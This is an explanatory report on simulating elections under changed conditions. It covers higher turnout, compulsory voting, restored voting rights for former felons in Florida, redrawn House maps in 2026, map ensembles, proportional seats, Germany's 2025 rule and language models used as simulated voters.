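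The result changed when the researchers asked the same nonvoters about parties instead of candidates, with 48% identifying with or leaning toward the Democrats and 45% toward the Republicans. If all nonvoters had voted and favored Harris by the same three points, she would have finished about a tenth of a point ahead of Trump nationally, effectively a tie. The candidate question is the better guide to a presidential election, but people who didn't care enough to vote may not have had firm views on the candidates. A campaign that brought them to the polls would have given them reasons to form some.

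Another reason for doubt is that 13% of nonvoters said they would have backed someone other than Trump or Harris, compared with 2% of voters. If everyone had voted as they said, minor candidates would have received about 6% of the vote. It is hard to believe that so many people would actually have done so, but the survey can't show which of the two main candidates they would have chosen instead.

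Pew's figures also show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of groups. College graduates were 41% of voters but 22% of nonvoters. Voters with degrees preferred Harris by 16 points, and those without preferred Trump by 14. Post-stratifying by education alone, which assumes that nonvoters would vote like voters with the same education, gives Trump a lead of about seven points among nonvoters. But nonvoters were also much younger than voters (30% were under 30, compared with 15% of voters), and voters under 50 preferred Harris, so grouping by age alone would move the estimate for nonvoters toward her. A good model uses both, along with race, region and past behavior, but the groups always leave out some difference between voters and nonvoters.

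Nonvoters don't have a fixed preference. In 2020 they favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 46% to 35%. Turnout was 66%, so adding all of them would have raised Biden's national lead from about 4.5 points to nearly 7. But people who were eligible in 2020, didn't vote, and then voted in 2024 chose Trump over Kamala Harris by 54% to 42%.

Part of that reversal happened because public opinion moved toward Trump. But only a minority of those who had stayed home started voting, and they may have favored Trump more than the rest did. An estimate of what all nonvoters want is therefore a poor guide to what happens when turnout rises by a few points.

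### Younger voters

Many proposals would raise turnout in only one part of the population. In *Re-imagining the 2022 Midterm Elections*, written for the advocacy group Equal Citizens, Lessig and Cook (2024) asked what would have happened if people under 40 had voted at the same rate as people 65 and over, which was 72% instead of 35%. They estimated a substantial change in the House and an uncertain one in the Senate.

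Suppose a third of a district's eligible adults are under 40. Their turnout is 35%, and those who vote favor the Democrats 60 to 40. Turnout among older adults is 60%, and those who vote favor the Republicans 52 to 48. The Democrats get 50.7% of the vote. If turnout among the under-40s rose to 72%, the Democrats would get 52.5%. That gain of 1.8 points could change the result in a close district but not in a safe one. The gain would be smaller if the young people who stayed home favored the Democrats less strongly than those who voted. This is possible because staying home may be a sign of weaker loyalty.

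Lowering the voting age adds a new group to the formula, with its own population, turnout and support. The analyst knows the population from the census but has to guess the turnout and support. Even so, some answers are fairly safe, because the group is small. If a British constituency has 2,000 people aged 16 and 17, half of them vote, and they split 65 to 35 between the two leading parties, the favored party gains 300 votes on its rival. That could change the winner only in seats with a majority smaller than 300. Doubling both their turnout and the gap between the parties would raise the gain to 1,200 votes, which is still less than the majority in most constituencies.

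### Extra votes and extra seats

A party can gain many votes from higher turnout without gaining seats. Suppose party A has 60% of the vote in one district, where 20,000 people vote, and 45% in two others, where 40,000 people vote in each. It has 48% of all the votes and one of the three seats. If 40,000 people vote in its safe district with the same split, A's overall share rises to 50%, but it still has one seat.

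The online appendix by Katz and colleagues gives the general formula. If U is a party's share of all votes, V is the plain average of its district shares, v<sub>d</sub> is its share in district *d*, n<sub>d</sub> is the number of votes cast there, and t<sub>d</sub> is how far n<sub>d</sub> lies above or below the average district, then

U = V + Σ (t<sub>d</sub> × v<sub>d</sub>) / Σ n<sub>d</sub>

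In the example, V is 50% both before and after the change. The last term is −2 points before the change and zero afterward, because turnout is then equal everywhere. Party A gains two points of the national vote only because its best district now has as much weight as the others.

Researchers sometimes equalize turnout to separate its effect from that of the district lines. Katz and colleagues, who prefer the plain average for judging maps, accept this for academic questions but point out that turnout is partly a result of the map. People have less reason to vote where the winner is obvious, and some skip the contest when only one candidate is running. An analyst who equalizes turnout across districts therefore leaves part of the damage done by a bad map out of the analysis.

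Mapmakers can exploit unequal turnout because districts must have roughly equal populations but not equal numbers of voters. Republicans can fill a district they hold with people who prefer the Democrats but rarely vote. They could lose such districts if everyone voted, so a simulation that spreads new voters evenly across a state would understate the Democrats' potential gains.

### Countries that made voting compulsory

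Some governments have raised turnout by law, so simulations can be compared with real changes. Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, studied Australia, whose states adopted compulsory voting at different times. Fowler compared changes in turnout and Labor Party results in states that had just adopted it with changes over the same years in states that had not. Turnout rose by 24 percentage points, and Labor's shares of the vote and of the seats rose by 7 to 10 points. Before the change, wealthy citizens had voted far more than working-class ones.

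This is several times the effect that Schickler gave for universal turnout in the United States. If turnout rose from 66% to 90%, the newcomers would make up about 27% of voters. To raise Labor's share by seven points, their support for Labor would have to be about 26 points higher than that of the existing voters, for example 71% compared with 45%. That gap is large but possible for a party founded on the unions in a period when class largely decided how people voted. Labor may also have gained because the parties changed how they campaigned, which a simulation that only adds voters would miss.

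In Austria, by contrast, compulsory voting with weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 points but had no detectable effect on election results or government spending. *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* compares state and national elections from 1949 to 2010 across the country's nine states, which changed their compulsory voting laws at different times. People who voted because of the law tended to be nonpartisan, with little interest in politics or knowledge of it.

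In Switzerland, by contrast, *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy* reports that a compulsory voting law with sanctions raised support for left-wing positions in referendums by up to 20 percentage points, because the sanctions brought in people with low incomes. People in a referendum vote on a policy, without a party label or a familiar candidate, so new voters may follow their economic interests more directly than in an election.

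The effect of compulsory voting depends on the country and on how strongly the law is enforced. A heavily enforced law in a country where the poor rarely vote can shift results a great deal, while a weak one may mostly bring in people without strong views. An analyst simulating compulsory voting for a country that has never had it needs to say which nonvoters the law would reach, instead of setting turnout to 100% for every group.

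### Florida and the 2000 election

Many American states take the vote away from people convicted of felonies (serious crimes), sometimes even after they have completed their sentences. Uggen and Manza (2002), in *Democratic contraction*, argued that at least one Republican president, George W. Bush, would have lost his election if former felons had been able to vote. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. They also concluded that at least one Democratic president's victory would have been in danger if states had barred as many people then as they did by 2000.

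They had no records of how former felons voted, so they used survey respondents of the same age, race, sex, education, income and marital status, and assumed the two groups would vote alike. This is post-stratification again, with the felons as the missing group. They estimated turnout at about 35% in presidential elections and support for the Democrats at 70% to 80%.

In *Turnout and Party Registration among Criminal Offenders in the 2008 General Election*, Burch (2011) checked the turnout figure by matching records of men who had served felony sentences in Florida, Georgia, Michigan, Missouri and North Carolina with the states' voter files. The match covered people on probation as well as former prisoners, because most people with felony convictions in Florida have never been to prison. In states where some of these men could vote, their turnout averaged 22.2% in 2008, even though Barack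 Obama's candidacy had raised turnout among black Americans. Burch's earlier work had put their turnout in the 2000 election at 10% to 15% in the four states other than Florida.

Men who went on to commit felonies were already less likely to vote than other people of the same age, race and education, so matching on those traits had overstated turnout. Burch looked at men whose first felony conviction came after the 2008 election, who still had the right to vote in it. Their turnout was about as low as that of men who had already been convicted, which suggests that conviction itself was not the main reason for the low turnout.

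The party figures were also less lopsided than Uggen and Manza had assumed. Among registered former felons in Florida, 84.2% of black men were Democrats, compared with 36.4% of white men. Some of the other white men had registered with no party rather than as Republicans, but many white men clearly did not fit the assumption.

In *Did Disfranchisement Laws Help Elect President Bush* (2012), Burch simulated the 2000 election in Florida with former felons allowed to vote, using the turnout rates of former felons in other states that year and in Florida in 2008. If their preferences matched those of survey respondents with a high school diploma or less, Bush would have won by 4,925 votes at 10% turnout and by 7,048 at 15%. His lead grows with turnout because these simulated voters prefer him.

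There is strong evidence against Uggen and Manza's turnout estimate, but weaker evidence that Bush would still have won. Burch replaced a guess about turnout with records. These two margins still take preferences from survey respondents who merely resemble former felons, and the earlier turnout estimate went wrong by relying on such respondents. In a race this close, preferences matter far more than turnout. If Florida had 600,000 former felons and 10% of them had voted, a one-point lead among those 60,000 voters would have given Al Gore the state.

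Penn Today's *Would ex-felon voting rights have flipped Florida for Democrats* quotes a later estimate by the political scientist Marc Meredith, for the 2016 election. He estimated that if all of Florida's former felons had been eligible, they would have cast about 102,000 votes for Democrats, 54,000 for Republicans and 40,000 that could have gone either way. Trump won the state by about 113,000 votes, so he would have kept it even if all the uncertain votes had gone to Clinton.

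But the same proportions would have reversed the 2000 result. Even if every uncertain voter had chosen Bush, an extra 60,000 votes would have given Gore a net gain of about 2,400. This comparison is rough because the parties' supporters changed between 2000 and 2016, especially among white people without degrees. But that change mostly helped the Republicans, so it is hard to dismiss the possibility that Gore would have won.

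Florida's voters settled part of the policy question in 2018, when they passed Amendment 4 to restore voting rights to most people who had completed their sentences. The legislature then passed a law, SB 7066, which required them to pay any outstanding fines, fees and restitution first. *Voting Rights Restoration in Florida*, a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, estimated the effect of the law before the 2020 election. About 49,000 of the more than 1.4 million people who could benefit from the amendment would vote with the law in place, and about 146,000 would vote without it. (The paper gives the second figure as 13%, but it is about 10% of 1.4 million, so the percentage seems to refer to a smaller group.)

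The estimate of 97,000 lost votes is more modest than a claim about who would have become president, because it needs no assumption about which party the missing voters prefer. That assumption is the weakest part of the Florida 2000 debate. The estimate still depends on guessing how many people would have voted if they had been free to. Because the law stayed in force for the 2020 election, records from that year could test the estimate of 49,000 votes with the law, but not the estimate of 146,000 without it.

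## Re-running an election on different maps or under different rules

Simulating an election on a new map means regrouping the same ballots into different districts. This is easier than simulating higher turnout, because the analyst doesn't have to guess what people who stayed home would have done. But voters in a different district would also have had different candidates, and might have voted differently.

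### Recounting the same votes

American counties report most results by precinct. To recount an election on a new map, the analyst assigns each precinct to the new district that contains it and adds up the votes in each district. If a new line cuts through a precinct, the analyst has to split its votes, usually in proportion to how many people live on each side.

The Texas Tribune (2025) reported a recount of the 2024 presidential vote under the congressional map that Texas Republicans were proposing in August 2025. Donald Trump would have carried three more districts than he did under the existing map. The proposal also improved Republicans' chances in two districts that Trump had already carried but Democrats held, giving the party five targets in all. The count of Trump's districts is close to exact because every Texan had the same presidential candidates to choose from.

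House votes are harder to transfer to a new map. Suppose a precinct gave 49% of its vote to Kamala Harris and 56% to a Democratic congresswoman who had represented it for twenty years. If the precinct moves to a district where an unknown Democrat is running, 49% is probably the better guess for that candidate's share, though neither number is clearly right. Analysts therefore often use a presidential or statewide vote in place of the House vote and separately estimate how the House vote differs from it.

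*Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, by Christopher Kenny, Cory McCartan, Kosuke Imai and others, averages the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020 so that one unusual year matters less. If D and R are a precinct's Democratic and Republican votes, its baseline number of Democratic votes is

½ × (D<sub>16</sub> / (D<sub>16</sub> + R<sub>16</sub>) + D<sub>20</sub> / (D<sub>20</sub> + R<sub>20</sub>)) × √((D<sub>16</sub> + R<sub>16</sub>) × (D<sub>20</sub> + R<sub>20</sub>))

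The first part is the average Democratic share, and the square root is the geometric mean of the two turnouts. A precinct that voted 600 to 400 for the Democrat in 2016 and 700 to 500 in 2020 gets an average share of 59.2% and a turnout of 1,095, or about 648 Democratic votes and 447 Republican ones.

Some of Kentucky's 2020 precinct results were missing, so the researchers estimated them by shifting each precinct's 2016 result by its county's swing on the logistic scale. If the county went from 30% to 32% Democratic, a precinct at 40% would move to about 42.3%.

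There are two common ways to get from these baselines to House results. One measures how far House voting departed from the presidential vote in the existing districts and assumes the same departure in the hypothetical ones. The other treats the departure as random, with a spread taken from past House elections. The first suits an election that has already happened, because the actual departure is known. Kenny and colleagues, who were looking ahead to future elections, use the second.

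### The 2026 House election on the 2024 maps

Axios counted ten redrawn states in June 2026, but Nichols (2026), in *Republicans see shrinking boost from redistricting*, reports that courts later threw out Missouri's new map. Cameron lists the remaining nine as Alabama, California, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee, Texas and Utah. Not all of these redraws were Republican efforts. California redrew its map in response to Texas, Ohio's constitution required a redraw, and Utah got a new map after a court found that the old one broke the state's law against gerrymandering.

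Many people judged the new maps by comparing seats before and after. *Texas Republicans' gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) reported the day after the election that Republicans in Texas had won only one of the five seats they targeted and lost two they already held. A Democratic redistricting group concluded in a memo, quoted in News From The States' *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026), that Republicans had made no net gains in the states where they had targeted Democratic seats.

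Both statements can be true without the maps having hurt Republicans. According to *The post-midterms analysis* (Pagel, 2026), Democrats won the national House vote by about 13 points, after Harris had lost the presidential vote by 1.5. Republicans would have lost seats on any map, so comparing seat counts before and after means blaming the lines for losses that the national swing would have caused anyway.

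Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, tried to separate the two, one state at a time:

1. For each new district, take the 2026 House margin and subtract the 2024 presidential margin. If Trump won a district by 10 points and a Democrat then won its House race by 7, the swing is 17 points.
2. Find the state's median swing, which one very strong or weak candidate can't distort much. In North Carolina it was about 17.4 points.
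3. Apply that swing to Trump's 2024 margin in each of the old districts, and count the seats.

In North Carolina, this means Democrats would have won every old district that Trump carried by less than 17.4 points. They would have won ten of the 14 seats, the same number they were winning on the new map when Trende was writing.

The table sets out Trende's findings. The last column is simple subtraction, with a plus sign where the new map left Republicans better off.

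| State | Republicans on the 2026 map | Republicans on the old map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gained one seat, lost two | Lost the same two, gained none | +1 |
| Florida | Held the 13th and 15th districts | Might have lost both | 0 to +2 |
| Louisiana | Expected to gain one after a runoff | No gain | +1 |
| Tennessee | Gained one, lost one | Neither | 0 |
| Alabama | No gain | No gain | 0 |
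| North Carolina | 4 of 14 seats | 4 of 14 seats | 0 |
| California | About 4 seats left | 4 or 5 seats left | −1 to 0 |
| Utah | Lost one of four | Might have lost three | +2 |

Trende doesn't give a total, but the rows add up to between three and six extra Republican seats. Without Utah, where a court rather than a party imposed the lines, the range is one to four. This fits Rakich's estimate of several extra seats. He found that the new lines helped Republicans in Texas and Florida and perhaps hurt them in North Carolina. According to Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), the New York Times found that the Republican effort had backfired only in North Carolina, and "only barely".

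Three analyses agree on the direction of the effect, which is reassuring, but they all relied on the same election returns and probably made similar assumptions. North Carolina is the least certain case. Trende wrote six days after the vote, when some ballots were still uncounted, and counted six Republicans trailing in seats their party was defending. Wagner (2026), in *How a GOP redistricting 'dummymander' in North Carolina backfired by 2 seats*, puts the loss at two seats. Sawyer (2026), in *Gerrymandering is Dumb. Just Look at North Carolina*, reports that Democrats won the 3rd District by 258 votes. No method that applies one swing to a whole state can determine who would have won a race that close under a different map.

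### What a recount leaves out

The single swing is the weakest part of Trende's method. *How Texas Republicans' 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* (Birenbaum, 2026) describes the Texas map as a bet on Latino voters, who had moved toward Trump in 2024. Nichols cites pre-election polls showing Republican support among Latinos collapsing in Texas and Florida. If heavily Latino districts swung more than the state's median, the method overstates how well Republicans would have done in the old versions of those districts, and so understates the benefit of the new map. Analysts with precinct results can improve on this by estimating separate swings for different kinds of precincts.

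Applying a statewide swing to the old districts also leaves out the strength of individual candidates. The swing would have put Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, in danger in her old district, but she won her new one by nine points, and Trende thinks her personal strength would probably have won her the old one too. In California, Republican Jay Obernolte was only narrowly ahead in a district that Democratic mapmakers had filled with Republicans, and Trende thinks he would probably have lost his old one.

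Trende also lists some effects that no recount can include. Redistricting can reduce incumbents' usual advantage because their new voters don't know them. Different challengers might have run in the old districts. In April 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act, and anger at the ruling may have raised black turnout in some states.

Candidates had already reacted to the new lines. Axios reports that Steve Cohen, a Democrat from Memphis, retired after Tennessee cut the black share of his district's voting-age residents from 60.3% to 31.7%. In Florida, Debbie Wasserman Schultz ran in a district that contained 2.1% of her old district's population. Republicans had spent $133 million on television advertising in 15 redrawn districts by late October, according to Nichols, and on the old maps they would have spent it elsewhere. Recounting the votes on the old maps treats them as if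 these campaigns had taken place in the old districts.

### Why the same map can help or hurt

Political commentators call a gerrymander that ends up helping the other party a "dummymander". Suppose Republicans have 220 of the 400 voters in a state with four equal districts. Their shares are 64%, 62%, 60% and 34% on the old map, and 55% in every district on the new one.

| Points lost in every district | Republican seats, old map | Republican seats, new map |
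|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |

The new map is better for Republicans in a normal year, much worse in a bad one, and no different in a disastrous one. So whether a map is a dummymander depends on the national vote. Trende argues that 2026 resembled the bottom row in several states, because Republicans would have lost so many seats on the old maps too. Political Wire's *Few Republican Seats Were Safe* (2026) quotes a Reuters count from shortly after the election, in which Republicans had not yet won any district that Trump carried by less than 11 points.

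Rodden notes in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* that the New York Times and Politico counted five new safe Republican seats on the redrawn Texas map and three on Florida's, while Democratic strategists were investing heavily in several of those seats. But the man who drew the Texas map later told Birenbaum that the targeted seats were meant to be "winnable under the right circumstances".

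Decision Desk HQ's *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering* had a reasonable statistical basis for expecting Republicans to hold most of the redrawn seats. Many leaned Republican by around ten points or more, and the party out of power had won only about one in ten such seats in the midterms from 2006 to 2022. But the swings in those years were smaller than in 2026, so that record was a poor guide, and relying on it was the kind of extrapolation King and Zeng warn against.

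### Comparing the estimates made before the vote

Axios calculated before the election that Harris would have needed a shift of nearly five points to carry a majority of districts. That figure is Trump's margin in the middle district when all of them are ranked by the 2024 result, so it doesn't depend on any forecast. From the old maps to the new ones, the margin rose from 3.1 points to 4.9, and the number of districts Harris carried fell from 205 to 200.

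Wolf (2026), in *How every state could draw a new House map for 2028*, made the same calculation for the maps that states actually used. Harris carried 201 districts, and Trump's margin in the median district was 4.5 points instead of 4.9. The old-map figures match Axios's exactly, so the small difference for the new maps probably comes from Missouri, whose map was still in the Axios count in June.

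In April, Axios' *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion. It applied the results of two presidential elections to the old and new maps and found Republicans favored in fewer seats than if no state had redrawn its map. At the time, Virginia voters had just approved a new Democratic map, which the state's supreme court later overturned, and Florida had not yet redrawn its own. Within two months, the estimated effect switched from hurting Republicans to helping them, mostly because the set of maps was different.

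Democrats did about 14.5 points better than Harris, roughly three times what they needed on either version of the new maps, so the higher threshold did not change who controlled the House. It might have in a closer year. If Democrats had run four points ahead of Harris everywhere, they would have won a majority on the old maps but fallen just short on the new ones.

The threshold also can't show how many seats the maps were worth in 2026, because it describes only the middle of the ranking. In a landslide, the seats in doubt are the ones Trump carried by 10 to 20 points. Recounting the 2024 presidential vote on the new maps gives Republicans four more districts, and Trende's method gives them three to six more House seats, but the results are close partly by chance. In Texas, the new lines turned three of the five target districts into ones Trump would have carried, and Republicans won only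 one of the five.

Estimates from before and after the 2022 election also disagreed. The Cook Political Report estimated beforehand that new maps alone would give Republicans up to three seats. Its analysis of the results found that redistricting had not hurt the Democrats and may have helped them.

### Comparing a map with thousands of others

The 2024 maps are a natural comparison, but they aren't neutral because politicians drew many of them too. To find out what a map would look like if nobody had tried to help a party, researchers use a map ensemble, a large set of computer-drawn maps that follow the state's legal rules. If Republicans win an average of 13 seats under the real map and 11 under the computer-drawn maps, the real map gives them about two more seats than geography and the rules would produce.

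Kenny and colleagues compared the 2022 congressional map with 5,000 computer-drawn maps for each of the 44 states that had more than one district. Their program works roughly as follows:

1. Start with many blank copies of the state, treating precincts as points linked to their neighbors.
2. On each copy, draw a random network that connects all the points without any loops, then cut one link so that a piece with about the right population comes off. That piece is the first district.
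3. Throw out copies where the population is too far off. Give each of the others a weight that reflects how well it follows the rules, such as keeping districts compact and counties whole.
4. Choose partly drawn maps according to their weights, and draw the next district on each. Repeat until the state is full.

The older method starts with one complete map and changes a district or two at a time, so each map closely resembles the one before. Drawing many maps in parallel reduces this similarity. Weighting the maps matters because the sample should represent all the legal maps. If the program drew odd maps too often, an ordinary map would look like an outlier.

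The researchers then ran every map through their election model, which includes a random national swing and random district errors. They added up the Democrats' chances of winning each district to get the expected number of Democratic seats. If those chances are 90%, 50% and 20% in a state with three districts, the expected number is 1.6. They calculated these averages almost exactly instead of simulating thousands of random elections, because small random errors from simulation would have accumulated across 50 states.

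They found that the real maps gave Republicans a total of 8.6 more seats than the computer-drawn maps would have in some states, and gave Democrats a total of 6.2 more in others. The net Republican advantage was about 2.3 seats. The largest Republican gains were about two seats in Texas and just under two in Florida, and the largest Democratic gain from a legislature's map was just under two in Illinois. In 20 of the 44 states, the difference between the real and computer-drawn maps was too large to put down to chance.

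| | Real maps | Computer-drawn maps |
|---|---|---|
| National vote Democrats need for half the seats | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| Districts within 2.5 points of a tie | 34 | 50 |
| Seats gained per extra point of the national vote | 7.8 | 9.2 |

Most of the Democrats' disadvantage would therefore exist even with party-blind maps, because of where their voters live and the rules for drawing districts. The clearest effect of gerrymandering was to reduce competition, as Republican mapmakers in particular made Republican-leaning seats safer.

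The 6.2 Democratic seats include gains in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Michigan, where courts or a commission drew the lines. The researchers don't count those maps as gerrymanders, so "mostly cancels" doesn't mean that the two parties gerrymander equally. North Carolina has since replaced its court-drawn map with Republican ones, so some of the cancellation is already gone.

The result also depends on which maps the real one is compared with. The simulated maps follow each state's own rules, so the comparison will miss any advantage that a rule itself gives a party. The researchers also assumed that the real maps complied with the Voting Rights Act and held the simulated ones to the same level of compliance. The method measures a map's effects but does not show why somebody drew it.

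The effect of redrawing maps also depends on the national vote. Kenny and colleagues drew their seats-votes curves for shares between 45% and 55%, but the Democrats' 13-point lead in 2026 is about 56.5% of the two-party vote. The New York Times estimated that with party-blind maps everywhere, Democrats might have come close to 290 seats, two-thirds of the House, including nearly 20 more in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. The contrast with 2.3 seats comes partly from the new maps and partly from the size of the landslide, since computer-drawn maps contain more districts that a swing can flip.

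Republicans gained a few seats compared with the 2024 maps and perhaps 30 compared with neutral maps. Both figures can be right, so a reader who sees only one needs to know which maps the analyst used for comparison.

Coriale, Kolliner and Kaplan (2025), in *Political Control Over Redistricting and the Partisan Balance in Congress*, used real election results instead of simulated maps. They compared states where a party controlled redistricting with states where it did not, allowing for differences between states and years. Republican control raised the party's share of a state's House seats by 8.2 percentage points over the next three elections. In a state with 38 seats, like Texas, that is about three seats, compared with the two that Kenny and colleagues estimated. For Democrats, the effect was clear only in large states.

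The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because a state that Republicans don't control may have a Democratic gerrymander rather than a neutral map. But real results already reflect retirements, new challengers and everything else a recount leaves out, so the similar size of the two estimates is somewhat reassuring.

### Seats by proportion instead of by district

An analyst can also keep the votes and change the rule that turns them into seats. In the Oregon example, Republicans won one of five seats with 43.7% of the vote. If the state had divided its seats in proportion to votes, they would have won two.

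Eggers and Lauderdale (2016), in *Simulating counterfactual representation*, wanted to know what such a legislature would do, as well as which parties would sit in it. They asked whether the US Congress would be less polarized if each state's delegation matched its party vote. They also asked whether the British House of Commons would have supported same-sex marriage more strongly if its members had matched the population in sex and age. (The Commons backed the bill by 400 votes to 175 at its main vote in 2013, so only the size of the majority was in question.)

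They used multilevel modeling and post-stratification to add up types of legislators instead of types of voters. In a hypothetical parliament where 80% of women and 60% of men support a bill, overall support is about 65% if women hold 23% of the seats and about 70% if they hold 51%. For Congress, the same approach requires estimating how a Republican from Massachusetts, for example, would vote. The state has had no Republican House members for decades, so the model has to rely on data from Republicans in similar states.

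This assumes that new members would behave like existing members of the same type. A Republican who wins a Massachusetts seat under proportional rules might not need any Democratic votes, and so might be less moderate than one who has to win a whole district there. Members' behavior would depend heavily on whether party leaders or primary voters chose the candidates. A proportional system would also help third parties, and the real votes contain little information about how many Americans would support a third party that could win seats.

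### Germany's new rule in 2025

In Germany, a recount of past votes under a new rule can be compared with a real election held under that rule. Germans cast one vote for a constituency candidate and a second for a party, and the second vote is meant to decide each party's share of the seats. Until 2023, a party that won more constituencies than its share justified could keep the extra seats, and other parties got more seats to compensate. As a result, the parliament elected in 2021 grew to 736 members. A 2023 law fixed the number at 630 and left constituency winners without a seat if their party's second votes didn't cover them.

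The effect is easy to work out for the Christian Social Union (CSU), which runs only in Bavaria. In 2021 it won 45 constituencies with 5.2% of the national second vote. The parties that entered parliament had 91.4% of that vote between them, so under the new rule the CSU would have received

630 × 5.2 / 91.4 ≈ 36 seats

and nine of its constituency winners would have stayed home. When Germany used the new rule in February 2025, the CSU won 47 constituencies and 44 seats, so only three winners missed out.

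The error came from changes in the vote, not from the formula. The CSU's share had risen to 6.0%, and the parties that won seats had only about 86.2% of the vote, because two parties fell just short of the 5% needed to enter parliament. The same calculation with those figures gives the correct result, 44 seats. One of the two excluded parties, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, did not exist in 2021, so no recount of that year's votes could have included it.

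Parties did adapt to the rules. Under a long-standing exception, a party below 5% still gets its full share of seats if it wins three constituencies. The 2023 law abolished the exception, and the Constitutional Court restored it in 2024. The Left had relied on it in 2021, when it won 4.9% of the vote. Recalculating the seats from the 2021 votes gives the party about 34 with the exception and none without it. In 2025 the party ran three well-known veterans in constituencies it hoped to win, in case it fell below 5% again. It won 8.8% of the vote and 64 seats, so it didn't need the exception.

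It is harder to tell whether voters adapted. CSU supporters who used to give their second vote to another party had a new reason not to, because winning the constituency no longer guaranteed a seat. The CSU's share of second votes rose, but the party was in opposition to an unpopular government that had just collapsed, and its sister party, the Christian Democrats, gained too. One election isn't enough to tell how much of the CSU's rise, if any, was due to the new rule.

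Even so, Germany was a fairly easy case. The ballot paper looked the same, voters had cast two votes for decades, and seats had been roughly proportional all along. Electing state delegations proportionally in the United States would change far more, including which parties run, where they campaign and whether a vote in a one-sided district is worth casting. Recalculating seats from existing votes would therefore be a much weaker guide to the result.

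## Using language models as simulated voters

Old ballots can't show how people would vote under a rule they have never used, or whether they would have voted for a party that did not exist. Some researchers now use language models to estimate this. Language models are the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The researchers describe an imaginary voter to the model, ask how that person would vote, and repeat this for thousands of voters.

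### From a census to a vote

*FlockVote*, a simulation of the American presidential election of 2024, works in four steps:

1. Draw imaginary people from census data and a count of religious membership, so that each state has roughly the right mix of race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion.
2. Write each person's profile into a prompt (the text that the program responds to), along with short summaries of where the candidates stood on the economy, immigration and abortion.
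3. Ask for the probability that this person would vote for Donald Trump, for Kamala Harris, or for someone else or nobody.
4. Average the answers in each state.

A language model put one imaginary Pennsylvanian, a white construction worker of about 50, at 65% for Trump and 30% for Harris. It put another, a Black woman of about 30 who works in finance, at 25% for Trump and 65% for Harris. If these two were the whole electorate, Harris would win by 47.5% to 45%.

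This is close to post-stratification, except that each group's turnout and preferences come from a language model instead of a survey. A 2024 survey of real voters contains little information about how they would have responded to a candidate nobody had heard of, but a prompt can describe such a candidate to the model. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) gives a candidate dropping out and a scandal breaking as examples of scenarios to simulate. Each run of 5,000 simulated voters cost about 25 cents, compared with $50,000 or more for a professional national poll. However, the model will produce an answer to any such question, whether or not its training text contains anything relevant, so the case for the method has to rest on tests.

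### Calling states correctly

*FlockVote* simulated 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states and predicted the correct winner in six. Trump won all seven, but the simulation put Harris ahead by 0.17 points in Nevada.

Calling six of the seven states correctly is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Trump won all seven and any program with a modest lean toward him would have called most of them. The margins were also less accurate than the calls. In a separate run for Georgia, the same model put Trump ahead by 10 points, but he won by about two. The researchers gave the same prompt to five other models.

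| Model, Georgia | Trump | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 version (used for the main result) | 49.6% | 39.5% |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 version | 35.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.7% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 42.5% | 40.9% |

Four of the six models have Harris winning Georgia, including a newer version of the model that produced the headline result. *FlockVote* calls the choice of model "fortuitous". But all six models put Trump ahead in Pennsylvania.

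Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, simulated the same election in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., with about 330,000 voters. They based the voters on real social media users and described each one by state, five demographic traits and recent posts. Their program assigns a probability to each candidate directly instead of writing an answer, so simulating each voter takes much less computation. It correctly called 47 of the 51 contests, one more than an earlier system in which GPT-4o mini wrote out every vote, but its errors in vote share were about twice as large. A program can call more contests correctly despite larger errors because a call depends only on which side of 50% a state falls.

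Most American states aren't in doubt, so the simulation's 47 correct results should be compared with simpler predictions. Assuming that every state would vote as it did in 2020 gets 45 right, because six changed sides. The simulation beat that by only two states. Uniform swing gets all 51 right. The national margin moved about six points toward Trump between the two elections, and subtracting six points from Joe Biden's 2020 margin in every state flips exactly the six that changed. Unlike repeating the 2020 results, though, this calculation requires the true national swing.

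All four of the states that Duan and colleagues' simulation got wrong were ones that Trump won.

### What the model may already have read

The program that Duan and colleagues used comes from a model released in 2026, so its training text very probably included the results of the 2024 election, a problem called training-data leakage. A simulator trained on the result can do well on a past election without representing voters well. That information doesn't help simulate an election that never took place, and it could pull the simulated answer toward what really happened.

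The simplest way to keep the result from leaking into a simulation is to use a model whose training data ends before the election. *FlockVote*'s main model dates from April 2024, before Harris became the candidate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) covers only the 2024 election because GPT-4.1's training data ends in June of that year. Another approach is to measure how much information about the result a model already contains. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which simulates the 2021 Czech election, does this by questioning the models directly.

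Kang tested four language models on six South Korean elections from 2017 to 2025, and left the 2022 local elections out of the data used to correct the models' errors. This was a fair test of the correction but not of the models, which all came out after 2022 and could have learned the result in training. They can't all have been simply repeating it, though, since two of the four picked the wrong winning party. The conservatives won 12 of the 17 regional contests. One model predicted exactly 12, and another predicted three.

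The American elections of November 2026 provided a cleaner test, because researchers could run their simulations before there was any result to leak.

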